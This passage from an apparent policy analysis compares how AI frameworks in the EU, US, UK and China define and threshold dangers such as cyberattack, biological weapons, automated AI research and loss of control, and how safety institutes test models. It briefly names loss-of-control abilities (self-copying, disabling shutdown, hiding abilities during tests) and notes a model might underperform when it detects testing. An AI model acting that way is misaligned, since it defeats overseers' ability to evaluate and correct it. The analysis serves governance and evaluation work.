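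A table that matched these texts by wording would show that most of them cover loss of control, but not that they disagree about this case.

Researchers haven't agreed on what "loss of control" means either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found no consensus when they reviewed definitions from AI policy and other industries. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by many governments, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, while the EU code also covers reversible losses. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. That wording might cover a bank's chatbot that starts giving out recipes. Definitions from other industries didn't help, because the phrase can mean a skidding car in road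 safety and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by degree instead. They rated twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for severity and one for how hard the harm would be to stop, and derived three groups. "Deviation" covers minor events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers very damaging events that people could still contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent ones such as human extinction. The copied weights would be a deviation. This is a good way to grade incidents, although the scales are arbitrary and both use economic impact as a proxy. It is less useful for setting capability thresholds, which they deliberately leave aside.

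They also leave out a slower loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes this gradual disempowerment alongside sudden escapes, and Chin treats the two as separate risks. No test of a single model would reveal the gradual kind, because it depends on how society uses many models over time.

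### The cross-framework table

Each column combines the main texts and testing programmes of one jurisdiction, as of early December 2026. The letters have these meanings:

- **N**: a text names the danger.
- **D**: a text defines it, or describes the outcome it wants to prevent.
- **C**: each company must set its own threshold.
- **T**: the text or the responsible agency sets a threshold.
- **E**: developers must evaluate models for the danger, or a public institute or the framework's authors do so.

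| | Seoul | EU | US states | US federal | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | N (chemical and biological) | N D C E | N D C E | N E | N E (chemical and biological) | N D T E (T and E for chemical and biological) |
| Cyberattack | – | N D C E | N D C E (unsupervised attacks) | N T E (threshold secret) | N E | N D T E |
| Loss of control | N | N D C E | N C E | N D | N E | N D T E |
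| Automated AI research | – | N | – | E | E | N T E |
| Manipulation | – | N D C E | – | – | N E | N D T E |
| Wider social harms | N | N; C and E if the provider finds the risk systemic | – | N | N | N D T E |

Only China and the US federal government have a T in the table. The US threshold is secret, so no public text in the table from outside China itself sets a level of dangerous capability. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion don't get a T because they describe the size of a harm rather than what a model can do.

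China has an entry in every row, but the entries come from texts of very different legal force. The thresholds in the first five rows come from the voluntary Shanghai framework, while those in the last row come from the recommended national standard for chatbots, which supports a compulsory security assessment before launch. China's rules are therefore strictest in the last row, where the American states have no entry.

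An E can also stand for tests of very different quality. The EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and usually outside evaluators, whereas California requires large companies to assess their thresholds but lets them choose the method. The E's for automated AI research in the American and British columns reflect testing practice. In 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested a Claude model on software and AI development, among other subjects. Much federal testing remains unpublished, so a blank in the American column means only that no public text or result supports an entry.

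The Seoul column has no C because companies promised thresholds for "severe risks" without agreeing which risks those were. Its entry for wider social harms is based on the text archived by AGORA, which includes a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks". The federal entry in the same row comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which isn't specific to frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's guidance that organisations map effects on individuals, communities and society.

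### What two earlier comparisons found

In its 2026 report, CSIS compared nine frameworks. Six were American state bills: California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS recorded the obligations in each framework, then compared the companies, models, risks and sizes of harm each covered.

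It found much more agreement on how developers should manage risks than on which risks to cover. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. Every American bill covered weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by a model with little human control. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, and the EU code goes furthest by adding manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

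The nine frameworks do agree, but they weren't developed independently. State lawmakers borrowed from one another's bills, and CSIS traces the similarities to a small circle of people and companies. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the report that preceded SB 53. The study also includes no Chinese or British framework. Its result shows that the EU and several US states could probably accept the same kind of document from a company, but it isn't evidence that China would.

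CSIS also makes the gap between American and EU harm thresholds look larger than it is. It compares the American definition of catastrophic risk, which requires dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage, with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death. But the American definition determines which risks a company must assess, while the EU's determines which incidents it must report. California's critical safety incident is a closer match for the EU's serious incident, and a single injury can be enough to qualify if a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights. The EU's definition still covers much more, including serious harm to property, the environment and fundamental rights.

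*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo from October 2025, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly the general standard ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. Ziosi and colleagues chose these frameworks as the most established, not necessarily the best. They compared each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility and setting criteria to finding, analysing, judging and reducing risks.

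The companies usually start with a fixed list of dangers, while the standards give a procedure for finding them. The EU code does both, specifying four risks and providing a process for identifying others. A company's list also depends on its criteria for including a risk. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and Meta's criteria are similar. A slow decline in public trust would be unlikely to meet these criteria, however serious it became. This helps explain why the wider social harms that the EU lists rarely appear in company frameworks.

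The memo also found that company thresholds are mostly qualitative and only implicitly tied to the likelihood and severity of harm. Even within one company, it is unclear whether a given level for biological weapons represents the same risk as the same level for automated AI research. Thresholds in any two filled cells of the cross-framework table may therefore not yet be comparable.

Even basic terms have different meanings across standards and company frameworks. In the ISO standards, "risk evaluation" means deciding whether an analysed risk is acceptable. In company frameworks, a "model evaluation" is a test of what the model can do. If a British institute reports that it has completed its evaluation, an official trained on the standards could wrongly conclude that the institute has found the risk acceptable. Even for "risk" itself, one ISO standard uses a definition based on probability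 and severity, another defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and OpenAI concentrates on the risk a model adds to a baseline.

### One open-weight model, two amounts of compute

Risk categories matter legally only if a rule applies to the model. Suppose a Chinese developer with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations and releases its weights for download in Europe.

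The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk because its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk, so publishing the weights doesn't exempt this one. The obligations apply even though the developer is Chinese and hasn't signed the code. According to Kodama and Chen, a company that hasn't signed can justify its own measures by comparing them with the code's, but it may face more requests for information. For a serious breach, this developer's maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its revenue ($6 million).

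The developer could reasonably contest the presumption, since a model of this size may now be well behind the most advanced ones. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter raised the same problem in July 2025. They had assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider triggers based on capability, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

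California's law doesn't apply, because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Shanghai framework has no compute trigger, so the model's zone would depend on its abilities and on the decision to publish its weights.

Now suppose the developer trains the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations instead, five times as many.

| | 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Same presumption, probably harder to rebut |
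| California SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties of a "frontier developer" |
| Shanghai framework | Zone depends on capability and open release | Same rule, but the model needs new tests and may change zone |
| US federal hacking tests | Compute is irrelevant; taking part is voluntary | No change |
| UK institute | No legal trigger; the institute can download and test the model | No change |

California's law has two tiers, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. With $200 million in revenue, the company would be a frontier developer but not a large one. If California can enforce its law against a foreign company, the developer would have only the lighter duties of the small start-up described earlier and would not need a capability threshold. The civil penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies only to large developers, so the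 company could not be fined under it for breaching these duties.

California's revenue test includes affiliates, so if the developer belonged to a group with combined revenue of $600 million, it would count as large and California would require a full framework for the same model. A small amount of extra training on laboratory data might make the model far better at biology without bringing it near a new compute trigger. Under the Shanghai framework, that improvement could be enough to rule out an open release.

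The EU and California could fairly easily agree on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the chairs' advice points in that direction. A shared threshold would make compliance simpler for companies, but the two laws would still cover different risks and let each company decide how much risk to accept.

### Which categories could be aligned now

Chemical and biological weapons are the best place to start. They appear in every column, and all columns except Seoul's include some form of testing. International conventions already ban these weapons, so governments don't have to debate whether they are harmful, but they still have to agree on technical details, such as which users and pathogens a test should cover. Nuclear and radiological weapons could follow later, since the Seoul statement and the Shanghai red lines leave them out.

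Governments could also agree on part of the cyber category. The texts other than Seoul's overlap on models that can carry out a serious attack without human help. They differ on attacks that people direct, and the hardest cases are political because governments do some of the hacking. California excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are dangerously capable at hacking. Governments are more likely to agree on a common threshold for autonomous attacks by criminals' models than on one for state tools.

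It would help to replace the phrase "loss of control" with a list of specific abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, disable a shutdown mechanism, or hide what it can do during a test. The disagreement about loss of control is mostly scientific. According to the House of Lords Library, experts differ on when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk. They can agree on how to check whether a model can copy itself before they settle that question. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher whom the UK government quoted at the Seoul summit, argued that thresholds "need to be interoperable", and a shared list of abilities would be a practical start.

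Automated AI research is less ready for harmonization. Some companies have thresholds for it, but among the public frameworks only Shanghai's has one. The obstacle is partly commercial, since leading developers want this ability and a strict limit would slow their work.

The disagreement over manipulation is deeper. Testers in Britain and Shanghai already measure how well models change people's opinions, and they could share methods. But setting a threshold would also require governments to decide when persuasion becomes illegitimate, and the American frameworks in the table don't have a category for manipulation.

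Governments are furthest apart on wider social harms. Capability thresholds suit these harms poorly, as Ziosi and colleagues observe of fundamental rights, because a model's test performance may not reveal them. China and the EU also want different things from the same model. A model that fully answers a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown could fail the Chinese assessment, which requires "core socialist values", while a model that refuses could raise a concern under the EU code, whose examples of risk include threats to freedom of expression and information. Better tests wouldn't resolve this disagreement, so a shared list of risks would have to leave such questions to each government.

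## Converting different thresholds into one measure

Two frameworks can cover the same danger but set thresholds that are hard to compare. For hacking, OpenAI describes what a dangerous model can do, while Google DeepMind describes how much harm a model would add. Comparing their strictness requires converting both thresholds into the same measure.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic into one measure, expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. They wanted a common minimum for each danger, but reached only a tentative one for hacking and none for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they measured the speed of progress instead of harm.

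### How the companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High: removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: attacks well-defended systems in new ways without human guidance | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None; version 3.0 of its policy dropped an unfinished one in February 2026 |
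| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the technical work itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes |
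| Automated AI research | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

A model that can attack reasonably well-defended networks from start to finish meets OpenAI's High threshold, because that threshold depends only on ability. The model might not meet Google's threshold if defenders could use it to fix weaknesses before criminals found them. Google doesn't put a figure on "severe scale", so an outsider couldn't confirm the company's conclusion.

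The baselines differ as well. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, but it gives no baseline for hacking. Google compares a model with a world that has no generative AI. When it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers which models other companies have released and how well those companies protect them. A competitor's release of a poorly protected model therefore doesn't affect whether a Google model has crossed the threshold, but it can make Google more likely to accept the remaining risk.

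Some of the framework wording in the paper has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The upper threshold in the table comes from an April version and is out of date, because Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps the three Google thresholds shown in the table and adds a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

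The definitions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* date from April 2025. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI was still applying the Critical definition in September.

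OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is separate from its Preparedness Framework and has risk tiers for the four risks that the EU code specifies. OpenAI (2026) says that the newer document explains how the company's practices fit European and Californian rules, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. An official converting OpenAI's thresholds therefore has two sets to consider.

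### The formula

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm a model adds in a year by comparing a world with the model to one without AI:

**Added harm = s × [(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)]**

- **N** is the number of attempts per year. N₀ is the number without AI and N₁ the number with it.
- **P** is the probability that an attempt succeeds, again without and with AI.
- **h** is the harm done by one successful attempt, which they measure in dollars for hacking.
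- **s** is exposure, meaning how much of the added harm remains under a particular kind of release. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1. Limiting access to vetted users brings s below 1, while publishing the weights can push it above 1.

They do this separately for ten types of attack, from password theft to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and add up the results.

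One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 more attempts, 60% of them successful, which would mean 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm.

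This calculation assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If their 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion. The formula allows for either assumption, so two people could use it correctly and get very different answers.

### Sixty-eight billion dollars a year

A model like Mythos Preview with public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across the ten types of attack. To keep that below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 divided by 67.9), or to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million.

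| Kind of release | Assumed exposure (s) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The exposure figures are Anterola and colleagues' estimates, not measurements. Vetted access looks safe in the table mainly because they assumed vetting would exclude nearly all low-skilled criminals. They acknowledge this and treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check. An auditor would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users bypass the safeguards and how well the company protects its weights.

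*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some idea of how demanding 1.5% is. It reports that OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests from testers trying to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one layer of protection, and a share of test requests is not the same as a share of real-world exposure. But a developer relying on refusals alone would want a much higher refusal rate.

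The $1 billion limit comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk and applies to property damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is an annual total that includes many small crimes. A hundred thousand frauds costing $10,000 each would also add up to $1 billion, but none of them would be a catastrophe. The paper uses California's figure only as a rough reference and doesn't argue that any one attack would reach it.

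The starting estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime costs comes from a separate study, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the exposure needed to stay under $1 billion falls from about 7.4% at the low end to about 0.7% at the high end. The FBI's count of reported losses for 2024 was only $16.6 billion, though many victims never report a crime. The authors also divided the $500 billion among the ten types of attack themselves, choosing figures that add up to that total.

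About $50 billion of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and business email fraud. The paper doesn't reduce this part for weaker models, so even a model that had never completed its main hacking test would add about $50 billion a year. With public access, that is fifty times the reference figure. By this calculation, models exceeded the limit before they reached the hacking ability in question, so the dollar estimate can't show where on the scale of that ability to set a threshold.

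The calculation also leaves out defensive uses of AI. The authors argue that even if better defences cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, the remaining attacks would still cost $18.25 billion. But most of that figure depends on a 60% success rate taken from a simulation. When they instead multiply estimated probabilities for each stage of a similar attack, they get 8.4%. Using 8.4% reduces the $18.25 billion to about $2.8 billion, and also using the lowest estimate of global cybercrime reduces it to about $0.6 billion, which is below the limit. Nobody has shown that this combination is correct, but the paper's main conclusion about public access is less secure than it looks when only one assumption changes at a time.

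### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold for hacking on a test instead of the dollar estimate. In the test, an AI agent has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. All models would have to use the same tools.

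| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The test is useful as a common measure because it covers a whole attack instead of isolated puzzles, and because the best models still failed often enough in spring 2026 for it to distinguish between them. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it on successive models, although nobody had independently replicated its results by July.

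Models do better when they can use more tokens, so the test fixes the token budget to make results comparable. The study behind the test found no point at which the gains stopped. A model that fails ten times with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion, and a well-funded attacker could use more tokens than the test allows.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

Two releases in the same month show what a common minimum would change. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and rated it High for hacking, which led the company to add safeguards, start a trusted access programme and publish its test results. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, did better than GPT-5.5 on the 32-step test and, in the authors' judgement, also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold. Under the proposed minimum, both companies would have had to strengthen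 their safeguards.

Anthropic, the company without a threshold, still restricted Mythos Preview to selected users, so it was not the more careless of the two. But outsiders had no way to know in advance that it would do this. A threshold would have let them expect the restriction and given them a commitment to hold the company to if it had decided otherwise.

The gap between GPT-5.5 (2 of 10) and Mythos Preview (6 of 10) is also less certain than it looks from these scores. The two models completed the same number of steps on average, and an earlier report put Mythos Preview at 3 of 10. With ten runs each, the exact 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, at about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview.

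### Why one success is enough

Anterola and colleagues require the lower bound of the confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run cannot decide the result.

Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above zero doesn't achieve its intended purpose, because a single success is enough to meet the requirement. With one success in ten runs, the exact interval for the success rate starts at about 0.25%. The lower end is also above zero with one success in a hundred or a thousand runs, and it is zero only if the model never succeeds.

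A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs, and a 63% chance in a hundred. A much more capable model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs and staying below the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold would therefore prefer fewer runs. The proposal would prevent this by fixing the number in advance, but if that number were ten, the result would still depend heavily on luck.

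Failures are also weaker evidence than the paper suggests. For several models that completed no full attacks in ten runs, it lists a success rate below 5%, but ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%.

There is still a case for a rule based on one success, because one success proves that a model can complete the attack, and a criminal can keep trying until the attack works. The authors also prefer zero as a boundary because they would have to defend any other number, such as 5%. But regulators who want protection against chance results will have to choose such a number. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5% would mean at least three successes in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would not have crossed that threshold, but it would have if it had succeeded at the same rate in a hundred runs.

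### Models since the spring

The minimum may already be too low to separate the leading models. OpenAI rated the hacking ability of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

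Crossing a threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's broad release on 3 September, while access to its most advanced hacking abilities remained more limited.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra doesn't include a score on the 32-step test. It reports other results, including 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra would very probably pass the proposed minimum, but nobody can place it on the same scale as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without running the 32-step test on it.

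Anterola and colleagues expected models to exceed their lowest threshold and outlined higher ones for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems. They suggest measuring the ability to find flaws with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks involving real flaws. The best success rate in a 2025 study was about 20%, but GPT-5.5 has since scored 82% on OpenAI's own version of part of the test, so the full set may not stay difficult for long. The higher thresholds matter more for current models, but they are the least developed part of the proposal.

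### Why biology has no number

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons look easier to agree on, but their similar wording hasn't made them easier to apply. All three concern people with limited skills or resources, and OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to known types of weapon. Anthropic wrote in April that it was hard to be confident whether its Claude Opus 4.7 model had passed its lower threshold. It also conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" met its upper threshold, which it revised the following month.

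For biological attacks, the formula uses the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, measured here in casualties. In hacking, researchers can check each of these inputs against crime reports, insurance claims and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't observe any of the inputs. Experts can still estimate them, but there is no record of past attacks that could show whether the estimates are right.

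The authors divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each. Language models are good at providing the information that some stages mainly require, but they have so far helped less with stages that need materials or practical skill. Suppose an attack needed only a sound plan and difficult laboratory work. If a model raised the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 100% while the chance of completing the laboratory work stayed at 1%, the overall chance would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

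The difficult stages therefore limit an attack's chance of success, but only while they stay difficult. Automated laboratories and biological design tools may already be making them easier. Some stages can also be completed in more than one way, and a second independent route with a 1% chance would nearly double the overall chance again.

Each available test covers part of the problem. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. An older study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without the language models of the time. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process, but other organisations can't repeat them. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the threshold of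 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model might also have performed below its ability if it detected that it was being tested.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can't yet set a threshold, but they describe what one would require. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with a range of uncertainty. Thousands of computer simulations would then combine these estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the overall chance of success more than doubled in at least a tenth of the simulations, provided the improvement came mainly from the stages that are now hardest.

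That last condition is questionable. In the two-stage example, better planning alone doubled the chance of success, yet the model would not cross the threshold because the laboratory work was no easier. The paper argues that improvements at the easier stages leave the overall chance unchanged, but its formula multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Ignoring a doubling would be reasonable if the chance of a mass-casualty attack rose from one in a billion to two in a billion, but it is harder to justify if the chance rose from 0.5% to 1%.

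A ratio also doesn't measure expected harm, because doubling a tiny probability adds much less harm than doubling a larger one. Even a finished version of this threshold would not be in the same unit as the hacking estimate. Comparing the two would require the missing numbers and an agreed way to convert casualties into dollars. The paper prefers not to make that conversion because people would dispute any dollar value placed on a life.

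### A break in the rate of AI progress

Automated AI research has no single kind of harm to price, so Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on a sudden acceleration in AI progress instead. A model crosses it if it makes progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI's wording and can be reconciled with Anthropic's definition by comparing the extra progress each implies. Under Anthropic's definition, progress runs at twice the normal rate for a year, so the company gains one extra year of progress. At five times the normal rate for three months, the company makes fifteen months of progress in three, which is also a gain of one year. The two match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three and both companies start from the same trend. Google's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either.

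To apply the rule, an evaluator needs a score for general ability. The suggested score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and can add harder ones as models improve. The evaluator measures how quickly a company's scores rose during a fixed earlier period, then compares that with how quickly they rose between its latest leading model and one released at least three months earlier.

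| Step | Calculation for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Rise since Claude Opus 4.5 | 161 − 145 = 16 points in 134 days |
| Recent rate | about 43.6 points a year |
| Earlier rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 16.4 points a year |
| Recent rate divided by earlier rate | about 2.7 |

Mythos Preview is therefore well below five. These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, so they can't be compared directly with scores from the public version. By the same calculation, progress exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's definition, but that definition also requires automation to be a plausible cause and refers to a full year of progress.

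The proposed minimum is also lenient because a company could progress at four times the normal rate for a year, gaining three extra years of progress, without crossing it. Under Anthropic's wording, one extra year could be enough to cross the threshold. The proposal uses the least demanding of the three companies' definitions so that all of them could accept it, but this leaves a great deal of acceleration below the minimum.

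The calculated rate also depends on when a model is released. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later with the same score, the rate would have been half as high. The authors would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. The rule can also detect an acceleration only after it has happened, and a large increase in computing power could cause one without any automation. The authors argue that faster progress would deserve stronger safeguards whatever its cause. That is a good reason to have such a rule, but a rule justified this way would measure the speed of AI progress in general, which isn't quite what the companies' definitions describe.

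### Trying the method on a Shanghai red line

The paper covers three American companies, but in principle the formula could also convert a Chinese threshold. The first version of the Shanghai framework sets red lines, which are limits on intolerable outcomes. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework's three considerations correspond fairly well to terms in the formula.

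| Term | What the framework provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | Threat source: who or what could cause harm | How many people would try in a year, with and without the model |
| Probability of success (P) | Enabling capability: what the model can do | Which users and agents to consider, and how far the barriers must fall |
| Harm per success (h) | The agents are "harmful" | A number of casualties, allowing for how well the society could respond |
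| Exposure (s) | Deployment environment: how and where people use the model | How much vetting reduces access, or open weights increase it |
| Acceptable total | The outcome is unacceptable | A limit in casualties per year |

The result depends heavily on the missing numbers, as an example with invented ones illustrates. In this example, there is one serious attempt every ten years, a successful attempt causes 10,000 casualties, and a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected harm rises from 10 casualties a year to 30, so the model adds 20. Doubling the exposure for open weights raises the added harm to 40. But the framework's companion for open-weight models recommends comparing the new model with existing tools and proprietary models. If those already raise the chance of success to 2.5%, the new model adds only 5 casualties a year under public access, or 10 with open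 weights.

An annual average is a reasonable measure for common crimes, but it can make a rare catastrophe look small. In this example, the average is 20 expected casualties a year, but the only event that could harm anyone would harm 10,000 people at once. A red line in this area would need to limit both the average and the probability of a very large event.

Hacking would be easier to convert, but the baseline would need Chinese data. The study behind the $500 billion figure scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and compared the result with global spending on security. A Chinese regulator could reasonably object that neither survey covers crime in China.

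The Shanghai laboratory could avoid that argument by running the 32-step test with the same tools, budget and number of runs. It would learn whether a model met the proposed minimum without estimating the cost of an attack. It would also supply the independent replication that the test still lacked in July, and could do this before deciding what score should count as a yellow or red line.

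## Testing the same model in several countries

If the Shanghai laboratory ran the 32-step hacking test, British officials would still want to know whether their own institute would get the same score. Government institutes have been studying this since October 2024 by testing the same models and comparing results. Their scores have sometimes differed even when they gave the same model the same questions.

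### Choices that change a score

If three institutes want to measure how well a model can break into a simulated company network, they have to agree on much more than the network.

| Choice | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|
| Model | A compressed copy may do worse than the original |
| Task | An easy task gives every model a high score, and a faulty one can make a capable model fail |
| Language | A translated task may be harder or ask for something slightly different |
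| Tools | A model without the right tools may fail, or use up its budget finding a way round |
| Computing budget | A low token limit turns slow successes into failures |
| Number of trials | With few trials, the score depends heavily on luck |
| Grading | One grader may accept an answer that another rejects |

### Three institutes and a school maths test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024, shortly before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes knew that some of their public benchmarks were too easy for leading models, but they wanted to compare methods rather than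 learn about the model.

The teams' scores on a set of school maths problems initially differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

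The second gap came from differences in prompting. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its prompt. All three scores were valid, but only the American one would have exceeded a regulatory threshold of 80.

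The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the instructions were all in English, which may have hurt its performance in the other languages.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

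On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English.

An AI model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often passed answers too readily when they included a warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, the tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what such a test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer and the human rejected it. Two institutes could therefore report different safety scores for identical answers if one relied on AI grading and the other on people.

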